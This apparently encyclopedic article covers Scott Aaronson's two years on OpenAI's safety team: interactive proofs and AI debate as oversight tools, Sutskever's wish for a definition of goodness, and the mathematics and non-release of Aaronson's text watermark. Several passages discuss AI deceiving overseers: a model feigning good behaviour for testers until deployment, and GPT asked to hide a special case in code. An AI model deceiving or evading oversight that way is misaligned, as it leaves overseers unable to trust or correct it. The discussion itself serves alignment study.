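# Scott Aaronson's two years on OpenAI's safety team, 2022–2024

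## Why Aaronson joined OpenAI in June 2022

Scott Aaronson is a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who works on the theory of quantum computing. In June 2022 he took leave to study AI safety at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that later released ChatGPT. He planned to stay for one year but stayed for two. The Texas Orator's *An Interview with Dr. Scott Aaronson* (2024) introduced him as a specialist in complexity theory and quantum computing who had more recently worked on AI alignment.

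AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want and not what they don't want. Aaronson gave two examples in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a talk from November 2022. The first was GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, which had learned to predict the next word of a text. If a user enters racist invective, GPT-3 may continue in kind, because its designers built it to continue text, even though they don't want that result. The second example, on a much larger scale, is a stock story in the field. Someone puts a superhumanly intelligent AI in charge of a paperclip factory and asks for as many paperclips as possible, and the AI converts the whole solar system into paperclips. Forbidding that one outcome does not help much, because nobody can list all the other bad outcomes.

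Computational complexity theory is the mathematical study of how much time, memory or communication a problem requires. Its best-known question, P versus NP, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most researchers believe that the answer is no, and that finding a solution can be vastly harder than recognising one. This may be relevant to AI safety, because people who could not match a powerful AI might still be able to check its work.

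In mid-2022 most of the public had not yet noticed OpenAI. Its main products were GPT-3, a neural network with about 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and DALL-E 2, which generates images from written descriptions. A nonprofit foundation controlled the company, whose founding mission was to make artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefit all of humanity. The company also had investors, paying customers and competitors.

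### A hypothetical question on a blog

The recruitment began in the comments on Aaronson's blog, Shtetl-Optimized. Several readers, among them Max Ra and Matt Putz, asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. He treated this as an amusing hypothetical and answered that money was not the main thing. He would need a technical alignment question, even a small one, that looked answerable and on which he had an unusual angle, because he had a terrible record of working on subjects out of a sense of duty. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, read the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious. Aaronson decided that he was after long conversations with Leike and others, as he recounted in *OpenAI!*, the blog post announcing the move.

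In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan for the AI safety podcast AXRP, Aaronson said that at first he could not see why OpenAI wanted a quantum computing theorist. He had studied AI for a year or two as a graduate student, around 2000, and then left the field. Just before starting at OpenAI, he spent a week in the San Francisco Bay Area with a stack of technical papers, meeting safety researchers, and found them more enthusiastic about complexity theory than he was. They wanted to know whether theorems about interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful and untrusted prover, could help people verify the behaviour of a powerful AI. He answered that they might, with more work.

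Aaronson agreed to join for one year. He would work mostly from home in Texas for family reasons, with occasional trips to San Francisco, and he kept 30% of his time for the university's Quantum Information Center and for his students and postdocs. He gave up teaching for the year. He told one student who had been waiting to take his quantum information course that students in that position had made him hesitate more than anything else.

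He also signed a nondisclosure agreement. When a reader objected that restrictions on speech harm science, Aaronson answered that the agreement concerned OpenAI's intellectual property, such as model features that gave it a competitive edge, and that the company wanted him to share his research on complexity theory and safety. The agreement did limit his public talks. In the November lecture, shortly before ChatGPT came out, he told the audience that he could not discuss what the newest systems could do.

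### Experiments or theory

Aaronson had followed the people who worry about AI risk since the mid-2000s but had kept his distance from them. He explained why in *The Singularity Is Far* (Aaronson, 2008), a response to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected technology to let people transcend their biology by about 2045. His most important reason was that complexity theorists, faced with a question nobody knows how to attack, learn to look for an easier one that has to be answered first. He saw plenty of easier questions to answer before anyone could build a human-level AI. He added that distant goals often turn out to be the wrong goals, that others were already saying what was worth saying, and that the Doomsday Argument, which reasons from our own place in history to the chance that history will soon end, ought to temper anyone's optimism. Finally, he guessed from his experience as an AI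 student that human-level AI was "many more centuries or millennia" away.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had long warned of the danger, replied under the post that Aaronson was confusing ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far off. Yudkowsky wrote that flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years away or impossible even when they were five years away. A reader of *Aaronson on Singularity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, complained that Aaronson gave no justification for his timescale. The critics had the stronger case on timing, and in the 2022 lecture Aaronson granted that Kurzweil had been far more right than most people expected. But Aaronson's point about easier questions did not depend on any date, and it was part of his reasoning when he joined OpenAI.

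By then Aaronson had come to believe that any science needs experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory to make progress, because either can show researchers that they have taken a wrong path. Without them, he argued, researchers may have nothing to do, even if their problem is the most important in the world. Quantum computing went for decades with hardly any experiments on an interesting scale, but from the 1980s and 1990s it had an exact definition of a quantum computer, and people could prove theorems about that. Deep learning, the method behind GPT-3, had almost no theory to explain its success but enormous amounts of data. Alignment had neither data nor a rigorous theory, and its researchers reasoned from first principles about an arbitrarily powerful intelligence. He compared this reasoning to theology, though he didn't mean it as an insult. He warned the students in Austin that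 with nothing outside to correct them, people in such a field may end up working on whatever its influential leaders call important.

Aaronson offered string theory as another field short of both experiments and a clear definition of its subject. Filan objected that parts of it have perfectly good mathematics. Aaronson agreed that string theorists had got remarkably far by studying pieces of it separately, and he recommended that approach to anyone in the same position. This weakens his argument a good deal, since somebody could have taken that approach to alignment well before 2022.

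Paul Christiano was an undergraduate at MIT when Aaronson taught there, and his course project grew into a joint paper on quantum money. He earned a doctorate in quantum computing at Berkeley, moved into AI safety, helped start OpenAI's safety group and then founded the Alignment Research Center. Aaronson credited him with bringing the intuitions of complexity theory into AI safety, for example through work on debate and iterated amplification. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person working with several copies of an AI assistant helps train a more capable one. Aaronson joked that he was following in his own student's footsteps.

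The AI systems themselves influenced Aaronson more. In *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, early in 2022, he described working through contest problems that DeepMind's program AlphaCode had solved from descriptions in plain English. AlphaCode generated a million candidate programs for each problem and solved only about a third of the problems. Aaronson compared people who dwelt on this to people complaining about a talking dog's grammar. GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 impressed him in the same way, and they gave alignment researchers something to experiment on. Researchers could deploy such a system, see what went wrong and test a safeguard.

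The experiments were much stronger support than the theory. Aaronson compared Christiano's theory to quantum computing theory as it stood in 1992, primitive but with room to build, and in 2023 he told Filan that the field still had no mathematical theory.

### "Reform" alignment and Yudkowsky's despair

In the November 2022 lecture, Aaronson said he had never entirely subscribed to the "orthodox" alignment movement around Yudkowsky, but now subscribed to a "reform" version. People in "AI ethics" worried mainly about present systems, their biases and their misuse by companies, while people in "AI alignment" worried that a superintelligence would kill everyone, and the two communities despised each other. Aaronson wanted one field that covered the whole range of worries. A slide in Aaronson (2023), in *Reform AI Alignment*, summarized the programme: "Whatever the worry, start where you can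 make progress!" He also disliked the orthodox idea that a small and unusually rational group should solve the problem without publishing, because secrecy lets wrong assumptions survive.

Aaronson told Filan that work on GPT-3 could help with a superintelligence because anyone who cannot stop a language model from giving out bomb-making advice has no hope of aligning something smarter than people. He compared this to P versus NP, where researchers have solved many problems that seem necessary for any solution, without knowing how far away a solution is. He added that if there is no path from today's models to a dangerous AI, then perhaps there is less to worry about.

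That last step is doubtful, because the orthodox camp most fears a sudden break. Filan suggested to Aaronson that the worst problems will appear only in systems clever enough to anticipate their overseers and deceive them. Aaronson replied that deceit would probably develop gradually, like other abilities, and that clumsy attempts would come first. He reckoned that GPT was about as good at deception as a preschooler. When asked for a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently from all others, it wrote one with a condition named "not five" that was true when the number was five.

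Aaronson said that if AI instead jumped from harmless to secretly plotting, he would tend to agree with Yudkowsky that humanity was doomed. He found the gradual picture "more plausible and also more productive to work on". A scientist may sensibly bet on the scenario in which work can succeed, but that doesn't make the scenario more plausible. The evidence for the gradual picture was that successive GPT models had steadily improved at mathematics. The evidence against it, which he acknowledged in the same interview, was that some models had improved abruptly at a certain size.

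Yudkowsky had almost given up hope. Two weeks before Aaronson's announcement, he published a long list of reasons to expect AI to destroy humanity. As Aaronson read him, Yudkowsky now saw no promising direction in safety research, because a clever enough AI would see through any plan and pretend to go along with it. Aaronson called it a "dramatic and ironic reversal" that Yudkowsky, who had urged everyone to work on the problem, despaired of it just as Aaronson, who had declined, was growing optimistic. Filan thought this went too far, since Yudkowsky still wanted people to try. Aaronson accepted the correction but expected that many people who saw such gloom would stop trying. Some readers in the alignment community were impatient too. One commenter on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* complained that some of the field's first thinkers had made no progress and had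 responded by dismissing everyone else, and wished they would try to solve alignment with neural networks.

### What he meant to work on

Aaronson arrived without a project. The announcement named three possibilities, all of them close to his old field.

- **Learning in dangerous environments.** Learning theory asks how many examples a learner needs, and usually assumes that a wrong guess costs little. Aaronson wanted a theory for settings where a wrong query might kill the learner. He called it "Minesweeper Learning", after the computer game, and hoped to characterise which games of this kind a player can win safely at all. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, pointed out in the comments that approximating the best long-run strategy is NP-hard in dangerous environments, though an efficient method exists for safe ones.
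- **Explanation.** When a deep network produces an output, what would count as an explanation of why, and how much computation does it take to find one?
- **Weak agents checking strong ones.** If P does not equal NP, the gap between solving and checking can be exponential. In machine learning the gap is real but much smaller: telling cat pictures from other pictures is easier than generating them, and the generators can in turn improve the programs that tell them apart. Aaronson asked whether interactive protocols, or debates between AIs, could widen the gap in the checker's favour.

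He did not expect to write code, having last done so seriously nearly 20 years earlier.

### Two objections

Within a day or so of the announcement, critics on social media accused Aaronson of waiting to work on AI safety until it was respectable. He agreed that he had waited, and defended doing so. He could think of almost no research programme that had succeeded over decades against the opposition of mainstream science, so he argued that the time to enter a fringe subject is when one can see how it will become mainstream. He had done the same with quantum computing as a teenager in the 1990s. He admitted that this reasoning might be self-serving.

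A commenter named niplav answered that the policy fails if everyone adopts it, because somebody has to take up a neglected problem first. Aaronson conceded the point. He wrote that every field needs its prophet, and named the physicist David Deutsch for quantum computing and Yudkowsky for AI safety. He added that a field also needs "gentrifiers", who arrive once clear technical progress is possible, and that he could probably only ever be one of those, because he could not bear to have no scientific answer to people who sneered. This was a claim about his own temperament, which was much easier to defend. The computer scientist Boaz Barak told him that the critics need not worry, because AI safety was not yet respectable at all.

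Other critics suspected that OpenAI wanted a famous name to point to and did not care what its safety researchers found. Aaronson said that he could not prove them wrong and that they would have to judge him by his work. He had been impressed by how openly and in how much detail people at the company discussed the problem, as if they believed what they said, and would not have joined otherwise. This is weak evidence, because it is one man's impression of people who were trying to recruit him. According to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI had about seven researchers on its scalable alignment team, out of some 400 staff. That is a small share for a company with such a mission, which gives the critics some support. But the same post attributed the number to a shortage of good candidates, whom OpenAI would gladly have hired. Such a shortage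 is an ordinary reason to write to a quantum computing theorist who has said in public what would tempt him.

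## Sutskever's request for a mathematical definition of an AI that loves humanity

OpenAI's alignment team hoped that Aaronson could carry the theorems about interactive proofs over to AI. In these theorems, the verifier can do only modest computations, while the prover can compute anything but may lie. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but a dishonest one has only a tiny chance of passing off a false claim, whatever strategy it uses. The best-known theorem, IP = PSPACE, dates from 1990 and shows that two classes of problems are identical. IP contains the problems whose answers a verifier can check in this way. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long that takes.

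Aaronson gave Filan the example of a superintelligent alien that comes to Earth. Besides beating everyone at chess, which would surprise nobody, the alien could prove to people in a short conversation that White can always force a win, or that perfect play leads to a draw. People would need to do only small computations and would not have to trust the alien, because false answers would almost certainly be inconsistent with each other. OpenAI's researchers wanted the same guarantee with a person as the verifier and an AI as the prover.

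### How a weak verifier catches a lie

Graph isomorphism shows where the verifier's power comes from. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one makes its lines match the other's exactly. To prove that two graphs are isomorphic, someone can show the renaming. Someone who claims that they are not has nothing so simple to show, and trying every renaming soon becomes impractical, since 20 points have about 2.4 billion billion of them. An interactive proof lets the verifier check the claim without trying them all.

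1. The prover and the verifier both look at graphs A and B. The prover claims that they are not isomorphic.
2. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B, renames the points of the chosen graph at random, and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to answer which of the two graphs it came from.
4. If the answer is wrong, the verifier rejects the claim. If it is right, they play another round with a new toss and a new renaming.

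The verifier does nothing harder than toss coins and rename points. If the graphs are different, a prover with unlimited computing power can compare the scrambled graph with both originals and always answer correctly. If they are isomorphic, a scrambled copy of A looks exactly like a scrambled copy of B, so no amount of computing power can tell the prover how the coin fell. A cheating prover can only guess, so it passes each round with probability 1/2 and all of 20 rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

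The proof of IP = PSPACE needs one more idea, which turns logic into arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then "x and y" becomes the product xy, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. A long logical statement becomes a polynomial, which also has values at numbers other than 0 and 1. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the verifier picks a point at random from a much larger set, a false polynomial will almost certainly give the wrong value there. A prover who lies at the start therefore has to keep lying in every later round. At the end the verifier computes the last value directly from the original statement and detects the lie.

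### The missing statement

In both protocols the verifier starts with something exact, either two graphs or a logical statement. For the claim "This AI will be nice to humans", the verifier has no graph to scramble and no formula to evaluate in the last round. In the November 2022 lecture Aaronson called this the main problem with the whole approach. The same difficulty arises in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. Such a proof needs a formal specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the program should do. For a sorting program, the specification is just that the output must contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. Nobody has a comparable specification even for "the AI does not kill humans". An AI that allocates hospital beds will sometimes make choices after which somebody dies, and the specification would have to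 determine which of those choices count as killing. Aaronson told Filan that he was never able to make interactive proofs work as more than an analogy.

### The weekly calls

Aaronson had a weekly call with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. Aaronson said in the lecture that he would describe his concrete projects, such as a hidden watermark for AI-written text, and Sutskever would approve and tell him to keep going. Then Sutskever would say he really wanted to know "what is the mathematical definition of goodness?" and how complexity theory would formalise an AI loving humanity. Aaronson would promise to keep thinking about it, but he told the students that it was hard to make progress on "those enormities". A few months later he told Filan the same story, almost as a running joke, and still had little progress to report.

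Aaronson was telling the story for laughs and may have exaggerated it a little, but Sutskever used the same language in public. A 2022 profile in U of T Magazine, *Heard It Through the AI*, reported his hope of growing an AI that "loves humanity". In September 2022, according to Futurism, he asked his Twitter followers whether the better goal was a superintelligence deeply obedient to its creators or one that "truly deeply loves humanity". These goals would need different definitions, since the first depends on what the creators have asked for and the second on what is good for people, including people who ask for something else.

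Sutskever may not have expected an answer. In March 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether there would ever be a mathematical definition of alignment. Sutskever thought it unlikely and expected several definitions, each covering a different aspect. He wanted to draw assurance from all of them together: how a system behaves in ordinary tests, how it behaves when someone is trying hard to make it fail, and what goes on inside the neural network. This suggests that he asked the question each week to keep Aaronson focused on the largest problem, and that he would have been content with a partial answer.

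### What a definition would have to settle

Even a partial definition has to specify whose values count. Aaronson told a questioner in Austin that almost everyone favours some democratic mechanism, but that nobody has worked out how to build one. Every activist with a preferred direction for AI will claim a democratic mandate, and a technology company is badly placed to judge between them.

Aaronson also asked how anyone could formalise morality when people cannot agree about it. Majority voting does not always settle the disagreement, as the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century. Suppose one person ranks three policies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no policy beats both of the others. The definition therefore needs a further rule, and people will disagree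 about that rule as well.

A definition also has to give the right answer in situations that nobody has tested or imagined. In the stock story of the paperclip factory, the owner's instruction was fine for every case the owner had in mind but failed in one the owner hadn't imagined.

The lecture went through three ways of giving a machine human values. The oldest is to write down rules. Under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, a robot must not harm a human being or let one come to harm, must obey orders that do not conflict with this, and must protect itself unless either of the other laws forbids it. Aaronson objected that Asimov's own stories are about situations in which the laws work badly. Asimov designed the laws at least partly to produce good plots. They also leave hard words like "harm" undefined, so somebody would still have to tell the machine whether surgery or a risky sport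 counts as harm.

Another way is to let the machine learn values from examples. It would be trained on the world's fables, novels, children's stories and Saturday-morning cartoons, and would generalise from what these stories treat as good and evil. This needs no definition and is much closer to how language models learn. The usual objection is that our present values may be wrong. An AI trained on the consensus of the year 1700 would have learned that slavery was acceptable. The approach also leaves open the question of whose values count. Adam Treat, a commenter on Aaronson's lecture, pointed out that OpenAI had already tried something similar with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that learned from human ratings. According to Treat, the company had picked the raters whose answers best matched those of its own researchers.

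Yudkowsky's proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", is meant to answer the objection about 1700. In Aaronson's version, people give the AI their moral views as of 2022 and tell it to simulate humanity in a discussion seminar for 10,000 years. The AI should then adopt now whatever values it predicts they would end up with. This at least allows for moral progress. But the people in the seminar might never agree, or might agree on something terrible, and nobody outside could check whether the AI had predicted the result honestly. An interactive proof might in principle verify the outcome if someone could write the seminar as an exact program, but that would require an exact model of human beings, which is at least as hard to produce as a definition of goodness.

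Learning from examples is the only one of the three that engineers can already use, so they will have to accept its weaknesses.

### Sutskever's side

Aaronson himself supplied a precedent for questions like Sutskever's. He told Filan that most people in the 1700s would have thought it hopeless to define exactly what it means to prove a theorem. By the early twentieth century Gottlob Frege, Bertrand Russell and others had done it, and Kurt Gödel could then prove his incompleteness theorems, which set limits on what such proofs can establish. Aaronson was arguing that a theory of explanation might one day be possible, but his example also lends some support to Sutskever's request. However, mathematicians already agreed about most individual proofs, so they could test a proposed definition against them. People agree about easy moral cases, but a definition for a powerful AI also has to get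 the contested ones right.

In July 2023 OpenAI made Sutskever co-leader, with Leike, of its new Superalignment team, which included Aaronson and was to work out how to keep superintelligent AI acting in humanity's interests. That year Sutskever told Time that babies were a precedent for less intelligent beings getting more intelligent ones to look after them, because parents care deeply about their children. He wanted to learn how this "imprinting" works and make it strong enough in AI systems that "they feel toward us the way we feel toward our babies".

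The parent-child analogy shows that a much more capable mind can care reliably about a helpless one. It also suggests that a definition may be unnecessary, since parents love their children without one. But evolution shaped parents to care about their own children, which is much narrower than caring about humanity. Parents also often overrule their children for the children's own good, and most adults would not want an AI to treat them that way.

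By November 2025 Sutskever had left OpenAI and started his own company, SSI. He told Patel that companies should aim for an AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically". He thought this might be easier than making it care about humans alone, because the AI would itself be sentient. He attributed people's partial empathy for animals to the brain modeling others with the same circuits it uses to model itself. A sentient AI might come to care about other sentient beings in the same way, because reusing circuits is efficient.

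Patel objected that most sentient beings would then be AIs, perhaps trillions of them and eventually quadrillions, with humans a very small fraction. An AI that cared equally for all of them might have little reason to put people first. Sutskever conceded that his criterion might not be the best, but still thought it belonged on a short list of ideas for companies to consider. He added that it would help if somebody could cap the power of the most powerful systems, though he did not know how. He also said that people might not like the results if a sufficiently powerful system pursued even a sensible goal, such as care for sentient life, very single-mindedly. This is a large concession from someone who had once asked for the mathematical form of such a goal, because an exact definition would be little help if pursuing it too hard led to disaster.

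Evolution was the best precedent Sutskever had for building care into a mind, but he could not explain how evolution had done it. He could see how genes might make people like a smell, since the nose has sensors for chemicals, but not how they make people care about their social standing, which the brain has to infer from many pieces of information. He had considered and rejected the idea that genes point to a fixed place in the brain, because people who lose half their brain in childhood still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half. He suspected that much of the difficulty of alignment comes from unreliable generalisation, which makes both a system's grasp of human values and its pursuit of them fragile.

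### Aaronson's restatement in 2025

A few weeks earlier, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment workshop, Aaronson had returned to the hopes OpenAI had when it recruited him. He still saw the same obstacle, that the theorems assume the statement to be verified already has a mathematical form. Speaking loosely, he asked whether formalising "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" was not "like, 90% of the problem". Even so, he hoped that something exciting would come of debate between AIs.

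Debate is attractive here because it doesn't require a definition of goodness. Theorists treat the human judge's opinion as an "oracle", a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Chen, Kalai and Xi explain in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) that the classical theorems about a single prover require an exact description of the whole computation. IP = PSPACE fails once the computation consults an oracle, since nobody can turn a black box into a polynomial. The corresponding theorem for two debaters still holds, because they can narrow their disagreement to a single question, and the judge needs to answer only that one.

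*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI, Alice, defending a claim that is true if most of the published papers in a field are correct and support it. Alice asserts that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so Alice has misdescribed at least one-sixth of all the papers. Her opponent, Bob, picks a paper at random from Alice's two-thirds, and the chance that she has misdescribed it is at least (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4. After 17 independent picks, the chance that Bob has found no misdescribed paper is less than 1%. But if Alice asserts that only 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single false one would overturn the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument depends too heavily on small errors. Li and colleagues, two of whom work at Aaronson's university,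 also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such problems if it treats human judgment purely as a black box.

Chen and colleagues do without the second AI because debate needs two equally capable systems, one of them truthful, and these may not be available. In one of their settings, they assume instead that changing a small fraction of the human answers would not change the result, so a single prover's work needs only spot checks. These results avoid the need for the missing definition, but they take the human answers as given. They also apply to claims that people can break down into pieces and judge now, such as claims about a legal contract or a research paper, and not to the claim that an AI will stay nice after its release.

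Aaronson connected that claim with generalisation beyond the training data. He argued that any model a reputable company releases will already have said in testing that it loves humans and wants only to help. The important question for him was whether it will keep acting that way after deployment, or is telling its testers what they want to hear until it sees a chance to act otherwise. He said that, from a certain perspective, this makes alignment a problem of predicting what a system will do on inputs unlike any it has met.

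Learning theory has had good answers to an easier question since the 1980s. Suppose a learner has to choose from a million possible rules, one of which is right. If it sees about 1,850 random examples and picks any rule that fits them all, then with 99% confidence that rule will be wrong on at most 1% of new examples. But this holds only if the new examples come from the same source as the old ones, so the theorem doesn't cover an AI that behaves well in a test and is then used to run a power grid. Neural networks often cope with unfamiliar inputs anyway, and Aaronson wanted theorems that explain why. He suggested looking at sparsity, where a system relies on only a few features of its input, and at maximum margins, where it picks the rule that separates its examples by the widest gap.

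## Watermarking and the other projects

Sutskever wanted something larger, but Aaronson chose problems he could hope to finish. In the November 2022 lecture, Aaronson gave three tests for a project. OpenAI had to be able to deploy the result in GPT or another existing system, the result had to address a real safety worry, and theoretical computer science had to be able to contribute. He had feared that nothing would pass all three, but his main project did. It was a text watermark, a hidden statistical signal in a model's choice of tokens that someone with the key can detect.

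Aaronson had students' essays in mind, but also propaganda, such as floods of blog comments supporting Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and forgeries that imitate a person's style to incriminate them. Nearly every misuse he could think of required hiding GPT's part in it, so watermarking might make most of them harder. Some colleagues in alignment told him that they cared about stopping a superintelligence from wiping out humanity, not about stopping undergraduates from cheating. In his 2025 talk, Aaronson answered that watermarking raises the general question of whether anyone can stamp an AI so that its output is always recognisable. This is a fair defence of the research, but the tool was aimed at people who misuse AI, not at an AI that escapes control.

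### How the watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. GPT had about 100,000 tokens to choose from, including words, parts of words and punctuation marks. At each step the neural network gives every token a probability, and OpenAI's server then draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different text each time. Aaronson's scheme changes only the draw, not the network or its probabilities. It uses a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key.

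1. For each candidate token i, the server feeds the key, the last few tokens of the text and the candidate itself into the function, and gets a number r_i between 0 and 1.
2. If the network gave the candidate probability p_i, the server raises r_i to the power 1/p_i.
3. The server picks the candidate with the largest result.

Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the function gives them 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7. The results are 0.6^(1/0.5) = 0.36, 0.9^(1/0.3) ≈ 0.70 and 0.7^(1/0.2) ≈ 0.17, so the server picks the second token. An unlikely token can win, but only if its r is very close to 1.

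Over many draws, each token still appears with exactly the probability p_i that the network assigned it. Without the key, the r_i look like independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. For any x in that range, r_i^(1/p_i) is at most x when r_i is at most x^(p_i), which has probability x^(p_i). If token i's result is x, it is chosen when all the other results are below x. The probability of that is the product of the other tokens' x^(p_j), which equals x^(1 − p_i) because the other probabilities add up to 1 − p_i. The probability density of token i's own result at x is p_i · x^(p_i − 1). Multiplying the two gives p_i for every x, so integrating from 0 to 1 also gives p_i.

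Aaronson first presented the method in slides, without proofs. Fu (2024) gave elementary proofs in *Theory Proofs for Aaronson's LLM Water Mark Method* and pointed out that the method is essentially the Gumbel-max trick, a standard way of picking an item at random according to given probabilities. The trick adds a particular kind of random noise to the logarithm of each item's probability and picks the item with the largest sum.

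### Detecting the mark

The detector needs only the text and the key, not the prompt or the network's probabilities, because it can recompute r for every token from the tokens just before it. In a reply to a reader of his 2026 blog post *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson called this the main technical problem his scheme solved.

The detector computes a score of ln(1/(1 − r)) for each token and adds up the scores. The score is 0.69 when r is 0.5, 2.3 when r is 0.9 and 4.6 when r is 0.99, so the high values that the server favoured add more to the total. In text written without the key, r is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each token's score has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

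Now suppose that at every step the network gives two tokens equal probability. The server squares both values of r, which does not change their order, and picks the token with the larger one. The detector's score for each token is therefore the larger of two scores, each with a mean of 1. These scores have the same distribution as the lifetimes, in years, of two light bulbs that fail at random after a year on average and do not wear out with age. The first failure comes after half a year on average. Since the other bulb has not worn out, it lasts another year on average. The later failure therefore comes after 1.5 years on average, so the mean score of the watermarked tokens is 1.5.

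Over 400 tokens, ordinary text scores about 400, with a standard deviation of √400 = 20, and watermarked text scores about 600, ten standard deviations higher. A detector with its threshold at 500 would wrongly flag fewer than one in 500,000 ordinary texts. When there are k equally likely tokens to choose from, the mean score of a watermarked token is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k, or about 2.08 for four choices. For unequal probabilities, the formula involves the digamma function and the Euler–Mascheroni constant, which delighted Aaronson.

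If the network is certain of the next token, k is 1, the mean score is 1 and there is no signal. Entropy measures how uncertain the choice is, and text with little entropy cannot be watermarked effectively. Suppose one token has a 99% chance at every step and another has 1%. The mean score is then about 1.05, so 400 watermarked tokens score about 419, within one standard deviation of ordinary text. Reaching a gap of ten standard deviations would take more than 40,000 tokens. When a reader joked that the watermark would turn "2+2=4" into "2+2=5", Aaronson replied that there is almost no entropy after "2+2=", so the watermark has nothing to act on. He expected most computer code to have enough entropy, since programmers can choose variable names and write either a+b or b+a. Another reader doubted this, because automatic formatters and the conventions of an existing program remove much of that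 freedom.

Aaronson proved that the number of tokens the detector needs grows at most with the inverse square of the average entropy, so half the entropy may require four times as much text. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (Lattimore, 2026) keeps Aaronson's way of choosing tokens but replaces the score. When there are only two possible tokens, with fixed probabilities and one of them rare, the new test needs an amount of text roughly inversely proportional to the rare token's probability. Lattimore, who works at Google DeepMind, also proved that no detector without access to the model can do much better, under the simplifying assumption that the probabilities at each step are independent draws from one source.

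OpenAI could instead have stored everything GPT wrote and looked texts up later. Aaronson thought this might be necessary in serious criminal cases, but it is hard to answer whether GPT wrote a text without revealing how other people have used it. A lookup also would not distinguish text that only GPT would have written from text that anybody might write, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

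Rewriting a text weakens the watermark, and Aaronson expects that no text watermark will ever be completely foolproof.

### Why OpenAI did not deploy it

Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, had built a working prototype of the watermark by November 2022, and a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal. Aaronson hoped that the company would include it in future versions of GPT. A student at the lecture asked him to delay it until after graduation in May 2026, and OpenAI had still not released it by then.

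In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that people at OpenAI had been arguing about the tool for roughly two years and that it had been ready for about a year. A person familiar with the project told the newspaper, "It's just a matter of pressing a button," as quoted in OODA Loop's *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*. The technology site BGR repeated the Journal's figure that the tool could detect 99.9% of ChatGPT's text. Such a figure depends heavily on the length of the text and on how many false alarms the detector allows.

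The Journal had also seen OpenAI's surveys from April 2023 (quoted in Willison 2024). People around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. But 69% of ChatGPT users believed it would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival did not. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, argued that with several good models available, a watermark on one would not stop determined cheats and would drive away its maker's customers. Aaronson says that OpenAI's leaders worried mostly about losing customers.

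OpenAI gave other reasons in public. In an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI said it had put audio and images first because experts widely considered them riskier. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector, but won't release it* (2024), OpenAI also called the watermark trivial to bypass and worried that it might harm some groups, such as non-native English speakers, more than others.

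The worry about non-native speakers is weaker than it looks for text they write themselves, because the values of r don't depend on a writer's style, so unusual English doesn't raise the score. The worry is stronger when they have an AI correct their writing, since the correction may carry the watermark. The commercial reason is the most convincing. Users in the survey objected to a watermark that a rival did not have, so a law that bound every company would remove that disadvantage. Aaronson had hoped that California would pass such a law, but its AI Transparency Act, as the policy institute CEPA notes, covers images, video and audio but not text.

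### Google, Anthropic and the European rule

Google DeepMind went ahead without any such law. It put a watermark very similar to Aaronson's into its Gemini models as part of SynthID. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2024) describes SynthID's method as a tree. The system draws candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and pairs them. A keyed function picks a winner from each pair, and the system pairs the winners again until one token is left. Google has let few people use the detector, so it has not helped Aaronson's colleagues, who keep asking him how to tell whether students are cheating. He mostly sends them to Pangram, a detector that doesn't rely on watermarks. One of his readers complained that Pangram had attributed to AI seemingly random passages of a children's book that the reader's wife wrote. An advantage of a watermark is that its owner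 can calculate the rate of false alarms in advance.

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output so that machines can identify it. The rules took effect in summer 2026. A study for the European Commission (2026) assessed techniques for marking text on how well they distinguish AI text from human text, how well the mark survives editing, how consistently it works, how hard it is to forge, how easily people can check it, and whether one detector could serve every provider. It found the existing techniques promising.

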